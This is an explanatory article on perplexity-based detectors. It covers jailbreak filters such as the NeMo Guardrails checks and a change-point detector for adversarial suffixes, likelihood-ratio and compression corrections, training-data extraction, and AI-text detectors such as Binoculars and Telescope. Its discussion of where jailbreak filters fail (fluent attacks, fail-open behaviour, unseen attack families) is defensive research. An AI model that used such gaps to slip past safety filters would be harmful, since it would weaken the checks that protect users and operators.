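Part of the problem is the cut-off, which was set at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench. That request is a poor guide to how varied normal prompts are, yet *SafeAligner* (2024) used the same rule, with GPT-2 as the scoring model, for the perplexity filter in its comparison of defences. A developer could instead set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of perplexity among past user prompts. The filter would then flag about 1% of similar prompts, though it might miss more attacks.

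### The checks in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots, includes two optional perplexity checks that use GPT-2 Large. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* lists their default cut-offs and error rates.

| Check | Flags an input if | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix and suffix | Perplexity of its beginning or end exceeds 1,845.65 | 49 of 50 | 0.04% |
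| Length per perplexity | Length divided by perplexity exceeds 89.79 | 31.19% | 7.44% |

The prefix and suffix check looks for gibberish at either end of inputs longer than 20 words. The minimum length excludes the short messages that caused problems for Alon and Kamfonas. NVIDIA set the cut-off at the second-lowest perplexity among the same 50 attacks used to measure the detection rate, so that rate is not an independent test result. The false-positive rate is more informative. It is far below the 6.3% that Jain and colleagues found, probably because of the high cut-off and the minimum length, although the two tests also used different ordinary prompts.

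The length-per-perplexity check instead flags long inputs that are easy to predict. An input with a length of 3,000 and a perplexity of 30 has a ratio of 100, which is high enough to be flagged. An input with a length of 300 would need a perplexity below 3.4 to be flagged. In NVIDIA's data, the median ratio was 47.3 for attacks and 2.4 for other prompts, but the two groups overlapped so much that an attack was only about four times as likely as an ordinary prompt to trigger the check. NVIDIA found that some of the false positives were mislabelled and many resembled system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot.

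NVIDIA warns that both checks are meant only for English and will wrongly flag code and text in other languages much more often. High perplexity explains these errors for the prefix and suffix check, but not for the other check, which flags text with a high ratio of length to perplexity. High perplexity lowers that ratio, so the errors would have to come from text that GPT-2 predicts well, such as long, repetitive code.

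NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* recommends the checks as a fast and cheap alternative to having a language model examine every prompt. In NVIDIA's tests on prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens, the checks ran in a separate container and took an average of 115 milliseconds on a GPU and about two seconds on a CPU. If the detector is unavailable, the toolkit logs the failure and lets the request through, so NVIDIA advises developers to monitor it.

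The default cut-offs are the same as in NVIDIA's *Using Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, which documents version 0.14.0. The toolkit now also offers a detector that classifies a prompt by its embedding instead of its perplexity. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024) found this design significantly better than existing public methods.

### Scoring by window

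Ordinary text around a short abnormal passage dilutes its effect on the average. A windowed filter avoids this by dividing the prompt into short stretches, computing the perplexity of each and flagging the prompt if any exceeds the cut-off. In the earlier 500-token document with 20 garbled tokens, the whole text had a perplexity of only 25.5, but a 10-token window inside the garble would have a perplexity of about 8,100.

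Each additional window adds another chance of a false alarm. If an ordinary window has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the cut-off, and the windows are independent, a filter with 10-token windows will flag about 1% of ordinary 100-token prompts and 39% of ordinary 5,000-token documents. A single foreign name or formula can also dominate the perplexity of a short window.

Jain and colleagues also tried windows of 10 tokens, again using the highest value in AdvBench as the cut-off. The windowed filter flagged an average of 8.9% of normal instructions, compared with 6.3% for the plain filter. With Guanaco as the scoring model, the rate rose from 5.7% to 16.2%. The plain filter already caught nearly all the attacks in this test, so windows could improve detection only slightly. They should help more when the rest of the prompt is long.

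*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes detecting obfuscated prompts with a simpler measure, the average number of characters per token. This needs only a tokenizer, which tends to break unfamiliar strings into short pieces.

### Detecting a change within a prompt

Later automated attacks add strings that read more like normal prose, which makes both the plain and the windowed filter less reliable. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a lasting change in the model's uncertainty partway through the prompt. Their detector uses the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each position, which the chatbot's own model computes anyway:

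1. Compute the entropies over the system prompt, and take their median μ and a measure of their spread σ, based on the median distance from μ.
2. Convert the entropy Hₜ at each token of the user's message to Zₜ = (Hₜ − μ)/σ.
3. Keep a running total Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ), starting from zero.
4. Raise an alarm when W reaches a cut-off h.

If the values of Z are 0.5, −1, 0.2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.8, the running total is 0.5, 0, 0.2, 1.7, 2.9 and 4.7. With h = 4, the alarm comes at the sixth token. The total was last zero at the second token, so the estimated start of the change is the third. Even a modest rise in uncertainty accumulates in the total if it lasts, whereas the effect of a brief rise soon disappears. The statistician E. S. Page published this type of test, known as CUSUM, in 1954.

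Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector with six open chatbots on 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 harmless ones. They chose the harmless prompts, many of them in languages other than English, to match the perplexities of the more fluent attacks. Perplexity over the whole message therefore had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51. The best windowed filter for each model scored 0.77 to 0.91, and the change-point detector scored 0.82 to 0.91.

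A further test with Llama 2 7B used fewer attacks and measured the rates of missed attacks and false alarms at the cut-off that best balanced the two. The harmless prompts had perplexities similar to those of the fluent attacks, or two or three times as high.

| Perplexity of harmless prompts | Change-point, attacks caught | Change-point, false positives | 15-token windows, attacks caught | 15-token windows, false positives |
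|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to attacks | 84% | 29% | 82% | 37% |
| Twice as high | 83% | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Three times as high | 84% | 18% | 100% | 99% |

In the first two rows, the detectors caught similar shares of the attacks, so their false-positive rates can be compared directly. The change-point detector's rate was lower in both. In the last row, the windowed filter flagged almost everything. A filter that refused 18% to 29% of harmless prompts would still be unusable on its own. The rates should be lower on easier prompts, but the experiment did not measure this.

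The improvement comes mainly from accumulating evidence across tokens, not from using entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the same running total to the negative log-probabilities of the actual tokens, which perplexity averages, AUROC on Llama 2 7B rose from 0.88 to 0.92. They kept entropy because the system prompt provides a baseline for it.

The advantage also depends on knowing which attacks to expect. When the researchers set the cut-off without one family of attacks, the detector did no better on that family than the best windowed filter.

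### Use beside a guard model

Llama Guard, a language model from Meta, can classify prompts as safe or unsafe based on their meaning, but it took about half a second per prompt in these tests. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their detector to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard. Of the 17,297 prompts in their test stream, 724 were attacks, and the harmless ones again had unusually high perplexity.

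With the first version of Llama Guard, the detector avoided 42.2% of the calls, compared with 18.2% for the best windowed filter. The share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%, while the share of flagged prompts that were attacks rose from 77% to 81%. With the second version, the detector avoided 33.8% of the calls, and the share of attacks caught fell from 67% to 65%. These are the largest reductions in calls at which the balance of the two error types stayed the same to two decimal places. At the cut-offs with the best balance, the reductions were 22.3% and 16.7%, respectively.

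All the attacks in the stream contained machine-optimised strings, so the test does not measure how many harmful requests without such strings the guard model would skip. A developer can avoid that risk by running the guard model on every prompt and using the change-point detector only as an extra warning, but this gives up the computation saved by skipping prompts.

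## Correcting the score with a second model or a compressor

A text's log-likelihood changes with its length, vocabulary, genre and repetition, even when none of these is what a detector is looking for. A two-sided test leaves these influences in the score and checks both ends of the scale. Most other repairs try to remove them, usually by subtracting a second estimate of how predictable the text is:

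corrected score(x) = log P(x) − log Q(x)

Here P is the scoring model and Q is a baseline that should capture only the irrelevant reasons a text is predictable. The baseline can be a table of word frequencies, another language model or a file compressor. A text scores high if P predicts it much better than Q does. Relative Mahalanobis distance also subtracts a baseline, but it uses embeddings.

Suppose a text repeats a sentence, and each extra copy has a surprisal of 10 nats under both P and Q. The copies lower the text's perplexity but cancel out in the corrected score. If Q instead treated each copy as new text with a surprisal of 70 nats, each one would raise the score by 60, and the correction would make the problem worse.

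### Word frequency and length

Linguists met this problem when they used language models to predict how natural a sentence sounds to people. "Tuvalu" is rarer than "France", so a sentence about Tuvalu usually has a lower probability than the same sentence about France, although both are equally good English. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) uses this example to explain SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio:

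SLOR(x) = (log P(x) − log U(x)) / n

U(x) is the text's unigram probability, the product of the relative frequencies of its n words in a large corpus. It ignores word order and context. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) credit the formula to Pauls and Klein, who proposed it in 2012 for a different task.

Suppose the six-word sentence about France has a negative log-likelihood of 20 nats under the language model and 39 under the unigram model, while the one about Tuvalu has 26 and 45. Their perplexities under the language model are 28 and 76, but both have a SLOR of 19/6, or about 3.2. If scrambling the words of the France sentence raises its negative log-likelihood under the language model to 36 nats, its SLOR falls to 0.5, because the unigram value stays at 39.

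Lau and colleagues trained several kinds of model on about 100 million tokens and compared the models' scores with crowd workers' ratings. The test sentences included 2,500 that machine translation had made unnatural to varying degrees. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), which looks back on this work, reports that SLOR was the most robust and successful of the scores. The best model, a recurrent neural network, reached a correlation of 0.53 with the human ratings, which left most of the variation in those ratings unexplained.

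Later results for SLOR have been mixed. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that SLOR performed poorly with the models it tested. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) found that SLOR and the plain average log-probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the other measures it tried, but no measure had an AUROC above 0.75. The same models assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80% of minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one small respect. Each sentence in a pair serves as a baseline for the other because they share almost all their words, but a detector that receives a single text has no such baseline.

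SLOR may also subtract too much. *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2024) found that it overcorrects for both length and word frequency in two families of transformer, Pythia and OPT. Larger models needed a smaller frequency adjustment because they were better at predicting rare words from context. If a sentence has already mentioned Funafuti, Tuvalu's capital, a good model may assign "Tuvalu" a surprisal of only 1 nat. SLOR still corrects for the word's full unigram surprisal, perhaps 15 nats, and so rates the sentence too highly. Tjuatja and colleagues got better results with MORCELA, a score that estimates the size of each adjustment instead of fixing it in advance. SLOR is still used, for example in *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025), a study of how small models handle a rare English construction.

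A more serious weakness of SLOR as a detector of abnormal text is that repetition raises the score. If the sentence about France occurs ten times and each later copy has a surprisal of only 3 nats under the language model, the total is 47 nats. The unigram total is 390 nats, because the word frequencies it uses don't change when a sentence recurs. SLOR therefore rises from 3.2 to 5.7. Correcting for repetition requires a baseline that can also predict the copies.

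### A model of the background

Subtracting a second neural network's score can remove influences that word counts miss. Ren, Liu and colleagues developed this method in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) to recognise DNA from unknown bacteria. A classifier trained on known bacteria may confidently assign a new one to a known class, and an estimated 60% to 80% of bacterial sequences belong to species not yet identified.

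The researchers trained a model to predict DNA one letter at a time. They found that its log-likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. This share ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, but related groups often have similar values, so it is a poor guide to whether a sequence comes from a known class. To remove its influence, they reasoned as follows:

1. Treat a sequence x as two independent parts, a background b (general statistics such as the share of G and C) and a set of patterns s that are specific to the normal data. Then log P(x) = log P(b) + log P(s).
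2. Train a second model, Q, on damaged copies of the same data, in which a random 10% to 20% of the letters have changed. The damage destroys many of the specific patterns but preserves most of the general statistics.
3. Subtract one log-likelihood from the other. If both models predict the background equally well, log P(b) and log Q(b) cancel, which leaves log P(s) − log Q(s).

The same calculation works for text. Suppose a normal letter to a clinic has 40 background tokens with a surprisal of 2 nats each under both models, and 10 medical terms with a surprisal of 4 nats each under P and 7 under Q. Its total surprisal is 120 nats under P and 150 under Q, so its corrected score is the difference, 30. A letter on another subject might have 40 simpler background tokens at 1.5 nats each and 10 unfamiliar terms at 6 nats each under both models. Its total is 120 nats under both, so its corrected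 score is 0. The likelihood ratio therefore distinguishes the two letters even though they have the same perplexity under P.

The table shows the AUROC for DNA and for two of the image comparisons that had first revealed the problem.

| Normal data | Abnormal data | Log-likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria discovered before 2011 | Bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 |
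| FashionMNIST clothing | MNIST digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SVHN house numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |

The ratio reversed both failures on images. In the clothing experiment, likelihood had mostly reflected how much of a picture was empty (a correlation of 0.85). The gain on DNA was much smaller. At 80% recall, the false-positive rate fell from 66% to 47%, which is still too high for most uses. The known and unknown bacteria come from intermixed branches of the same family tree, so they may differ too little for any background correction to separate them well.

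This method also needs some idea of what abnormal data look like. The researchers chose the amount of damage using other abnormal examples, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, though they report that simulated examples can be used instead. With too little damage, Q would learn the same patterns as P, and with too much, it would no longer match the background. They suggested that text might divide into common function words and meaningful words, but did not test the method on text.

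### A model before and after fine-tuning

A developer who has adapted a language model to one kind of text already has a suitable pair. In Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, the base model supplies the baseline:

corrected score(x) = log P_tuned(x) − log P_base(x)

The paper uses the inverse ratio, which gives the same ranking in reverse. For example, a contract might have a loss of 1.8 nats per token under a model fine-tuned on legal documents and 2.5 under its base model, for a score of 0.7 per token. A page that repeats a recipe might have a loss of 0.6 under the fine-tuned model and 0.5 under the base, for a score of −0.1. Perplexity alone would make the recipe look more normal than the contract. The ratio corrects this because both models can predict repetition.

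Zhang and colleagues justify the ratio with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It implies that if a text's true probabilities under the normal and abnormal sources were known, no other score could catch more abnormal texts at the same false-positive rate. In practice the abnormal source is unknown, so every method has to make an assumption about it. Ranking by likelihood alone assumes that the abnormal source produces all strings with equal probability. Using a base model assumes that abnormal input will be ordinary human language on some other subject.

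They tested the idea with Llama 2 and Mistral models. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned only on normal texts. ("Likelihood" is that of the fine-tuned or base model's whole text, without division by length.)

| Normal texts | Abnormal texts | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | SST-2 film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | RTE sentence pairs | 0.063 | 1.000 |
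| Newsgroup posts | IMDB film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| SNIPS requests to an assistant | Requests about weather and restaurants | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 requests | Requests outside the known classes | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| SpamAssassin emails | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The jump from 0.008 to 1.000 is less remarkable than it looks, because newsgroup posts are far longer than SST-2 reviews and perplexity would already have removed much of the effect of length. Uppaal and colleagues had also used embeddings to get nearly perfect results on these easy comparisons. The results on requests are better evidence, because those texts belong to the same domain. On CLINC150, however, an earlier method that used the labels of the 150 known classes reached 0.982.

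For text messages, the guess about abnormal text was wrong. Spammers misspell words on purpose to evade filters, and such text is improbable under both models. If a misspelled word has a negative log-likelihood of 12 nats under each model, it raises the perplexity of the message but adds nothing to the difference between the models. Zhang and colleagues explain the drop from 0.960 to 0.866 this way, and they attribute the slight drop on SpamAssassin to email headers, which also differ from natural language. When they fine-tuned the baseline on spam, the AUROC for text messages rose to 1.000, but this requires labelled examples, which perplexity was supposed to make unnecessary.

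Short questions caused another failure. The researchers wanted to detect non-mathematical questions given to MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematical problems. They used school mathematics problems as the normal data. When computed on the question alone, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.11 for general-knowledge questions from SQuAD and 0.05 for yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. It did well only on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, with an AUROC of 0.98.

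Zhang and colleagues blame the brevity of the questions, but their examples suggest another cause. The base model gave a question about selling duck eggs a much higher probability than MetaMath did, with a log-ratio of 74. MetaMath had therefore become worse at predicting mathematical questions, the text it should have predicted best. This might be because developers often train such models to predict only the answers, although Zhang and colleagues don't say whether MetaMath's developers did so.

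The proposed solution is to have MetaMath answer the question, then compute the ratio on the answer, conditioned on the question. This raised the AUROC to 0.69 for SQuAD and 0.72 for BoolQ. When asked about subjects other than mathematics, MetaMath sometimes performed pointless calculations or repeated a sentence indefinitely. The answer thus provides evidence not found in the question, but an AUROC near 0.7 is too low for a system that refuses questions automatically.

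### Subtracting the compressed size

A file compressor can replace the second model. Compressors such as PNG for images and zlib for text shorten a file by encoding its regularities, so simple or repetitive content takes fewer bits. Serrà and colleagues, who had found that image models favour simple pictures, subtract this size from the number of bits the model needs:

S(x) = −log₂ P(x) − L(x)

L(x) is the compressed size, and both terms are in bits per colour value. A high S is a sign of abnormal input. The score is again a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that encodes x in L bits can be treated as a model that gives x the probability 2^(−L).

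In the Glow results from 2018, the average CIFAR-10 test photograph took 3.46 bits per value and the average house-number image took 2.39. If their compressed sizes were 5.5 and 3.2 bits, S would be −2.04 for the photograph and −0.81 for the house-number image. The house-number image would now look more abnormal. A uniform image that takes 0.59 bits and compresses to 0.1 would have an S of 0.49, the highest of the three.

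Serrà and colleagues suggest zero as one possible cut-off, since a positive S means that the general-purpose compressor encodes the input in fewer bits than a model trained on the normal data. In this example, that cut-off would flag the uniform image but miss the house number. If the compressor is much weaker than the model, nearly all scores fall below zero, so a developer would do better to set the cut-off from normal data.

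With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers and from 0.024 to 1.000 for uniform images. The AUROC for random noise stayed at 1.000, so the corrected score detected both the simplest and the most complex images. The correction helped less where complexity was not the problem. The AUROC for CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs, rose only from 0.582 to 0.736. The AUROC for TinyImageNet, another collection of photographs, fell from 0.642 to 0.589 when the model was PixelCNN++.

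The best-known use of compression on text, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini and colleagues, 2020), was part of a search for passages that GPT-2 had memorised. The researchers generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens and inspected those with the lowest perplexity, expecting memorised text to be the easiest to predict. They found some memorised text, including the MIT software licence and several hundred copies of a streaming site's user guidelines. But the low-perplexity samples also included false positives. Most of these were repetitive strings such as "I love you. I love you", and others were trivially predictable, such as the numbers from 1 to 100.

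They therefore divided each sample's log-perplexity by its size in bits after zlib compression, and looked for the lowest ratios. Invented figures for four samples of equal length show the effect:

| Sample | Log-perplexity | zlib size in bits | Ratio × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence, repeated | 0.2 | 200 | 1.00 |
| Memorised licence | 0.4 | 4,800 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary new prose | 2.5 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
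| Random characters | 8.0 | 4,000 | 2.00 |

Perplexity ranks the repeated sentence as the most likely to be memorised. The ratio puts the licence first, because GPT-2 can predict it and zlib cannot. In this example, a detector of abnormal text could flag high ratios, since repetition and random characters both have higher ratios than ordinary prose. Carlini and colleagues did not test that use. Their formula also requires samples of equal length, because log-perplexity is an average and zlib size is a total. For texts of different lengths, one would divide the total log-likelihood by the compressed size.

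When GPT-2 sampled each token from the 40 most probable, 9% of the inspected texts with the lowest perplexity were memorised, compared with 59% of the 100 texts chosen by the zlib ratio. The zlib figure rose to 67% when GPT-2 continued short extracts from web pages. The researchers confirmed the matches by searching the web, and OpenAI checked them against the training data.

They also tried smaller versions of GPT-2 as the baseline, assuming that a smaller model memorises less, which selected rarer passages. Among the texts selected with GPT-2 Small, 13 contained random-looking strings such as identification codes, compared with one among those selected with zlib. Each baseline ranks a different kind of text highest, and none is best for every search.

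The zlib correction helps only where texts vary in how repetitive they are. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) used it with GPT-Neo to choose among possible continuations of a passage and found only a marginal improvement, perhaps because few candidates were repetitive. Compression shortens exact repeats but not a passage that repeats an idea in new words. It also barely shortens a one-line message, so there is little to correct.

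### Comparing surprise with expected surprise

AI-text detectors also have to score an answer without its prompt, which affects how predictable the answer is. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. A chatbot asked to describe a capybara who is an astrophysicist will write sentences that are easy to predict from that request but surprising without it. A detector that flags low-perplexity text as AI-written will classify them as human writing.

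Their detector, Binoculars, divides the text's log-perplexity by its log cross-perplexity, an estimate of how surprising a language model's own choice of words would be at the same points in the text. If A and B are two language models,

Binoculars(x) = log-perplexity of x under A / average over i of [ −Σ B(v) log A(v) ]

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next at position i. A is the model Falcon-7B-Instruct and B is Falcon-7B, the version without instruction training. The detector flags a text as machine-written if the result is below 0.901.

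Suppose at some point A gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and B gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected surprise is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.83 nats. The actual surprise is 0.51 nats if the writer chooses the first token and 2.30 if the writer chooses the third. The detector averages the actual and expected surprise over the whole text, then divides the first average by the second. A writer who often chooses words other than those the models rate most likely therefore gets a high score, even on a predictable subject.

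If A and B were the same model, the denominator would be the average entropy from the theorem by Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai. A long random sample from that model would then score close to 1. Using two different models makes the denominator somewhat larger, and chatbots usually avoid improbable tokens, so machine text tends to score below 1. A GPT-4 text about the capybara had a log-perplexity of 2.20, higher than the average for human writing, but its Binoculars score was 0.73, so its log cross-perplexity must have been about 3.0.

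In tests with 2023 models, Binoculars detected over 90% of the news articles, stories and student essays written by ChatGPT, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It also detected about 90% of a varied set of GPT-4 answers. Asking a Llama 2 model to write like a pirate lowered the detection rate by only one percentage point.

Binoculars did much better on non-native writers than the seven early detectors. It correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for learners of English, and its accuracy was the same after the grammar was corrected. The experiment had no essays by native speakers, so it cannot rule out a small difference between the groups, but it does show that a detector can use perplexity without flagging most learners' essays.

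Binoculars still flags some memorised text as machine-written. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of eleven famous texts fell below the threshold. Memorisation makes the actual words far more predictable relative to the baseline, which is the same pattern the detector uses to identify machine writing. Hans and colleagues accept this as consistent with the tool's purpose, since a language model could have produced those texts.

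The correction is also specific to AI-text detection. Random tokens scored about 1.35 on average, compared with about 1 for human writing, so the detector confidently classifies gibberish as human. Loops bring both the numerator and denominator of the ratio close to zero, so a trivial difference between the models could change the classification. For example, a log-perplexity of 0.02 divided by 0.03 gives 0.67, while 0.04 divided by 0.03 gives 1.33.

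Binoculars needs two models that share a tokenizer, perform about equally well, and can handle the language of the text. In languages that are rare in web data, it produced few false positives but missed much of the machine-written text, probably because the Falcon models it used were weak in those languages.

### When the correction removes useful information

A correction can make detection worse if the influence it removes helps separate normal from abnormal text. For example, in *Telescope* (ICML 2026), Nassif and Cooper used SmolLM-360M, a small open model, to distinguish human-written web pages in FineWeb from machine-written text in Cosmopedia, both part of the model's own training data. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.952, while Binoculars had 0.769.

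Nassif and Cooper don't explain the gap. Cosmopedia's tidy, explanatory prose may be more predictable than web pages in both wording and subject. Perplexity would benefit from this difference in genre, which Binoculars is designed to remove. If so, perplexity's advantage came partly from the difference between the two collections and might disappear on human-written textbooks.

Their own score, Telescope Perplexity, has no baseline to subtract. It changes the question put to a single model:

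Telescope(x) = −(1/n) × [ log P(x₁ | x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁ x₂) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ) ]

Each term in the Telescope score is based on the probability that the token just read will immediately occur again. After "the cat sat", ordinary perplexity uses the probability of "sat" given "the cat", whereas Telescope uses the probability of a second "sat". If the repeats in a three-token text have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, the score is the average of their negative natural logarithms (6.9, 9.2 and 11.5), which is 9.2. A high score means that the model assigns a very low probability to immediate repetition, and the detector then flags the text as machine-written.

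As an explanation, *Telescope* proposes that language models learn early in training to avoid repeating a token and never unlearn this. Text written by one model would then trigger the same tendency in another model more strongly than human text does. In support, the paper reports that the score of text from Pythia models rose sharply early in the models' training and then levelled off. This shows when the signal appears, but not that a tendency to avoid repetition causes it.

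The table compares the AUROC of the three scores in some of their tests. The first row uses SmolLM-360M, and the other rows are averages over 12 scoring models.

| Test | Perplexity | Binoculars | Telescope |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb and Cosmopedia | 0.952 | 0.769 | 0.996 |
| HC3 answers | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Non-native English, GPT-4o mini rewrites | 0.825 | 0.796 | 1.000 |
| Creative writing, Claude | 0.893 | 0.829 | 0.966 |
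| Essays, GPT-4o | 0.994 | 0.855 | 0.981 |
| Essays, DeepSeek V3 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.985 |
| News, ChatGPT | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.905 |
| News, Claude | 0.872 | 0.893 | 0.880 |

With results averaged in this way, plain perplexity beat Binoculars on 13 of the 15 datasets and beat Telescope on 7, so the correction in Binoculars usually reduced AUROC in these experiments. The experiments may have put Binoculars at a disadvantage, since averaging over 12 scoring models includes pairs that match less well than the Falcon models its developers chose. Hans and colleagues also warn that AUROC is a poor guide to performance at false-positive rates below 1%, where Binoculars had done best and where a school would need to operate.

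Some of the tests also seem easy for perplexity. It averaged 0.995 on HC3 here, but Baidya and colleagues measured about 0.9 after matching the lengths of human and machine answers. The machine texts also come from models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, which newer models have since replaced.

Telescope separated human texts in non-native English from AI rewrites almost perfectly. Nassif and Cooper conclude that it is less prone to bias against non-native writers, but to establish this they would need to compare false-positive rates for native and non-native writers at the same cut-off. They acknowledge that Telescope is weaker on formulaic genres such as poetry and some news. On news by Claude, with a cut-off chosen on the other datasets, its F1 score (which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct) was 0.69, compared with 0.76 for perplexity and 0.80 for Binoculars.
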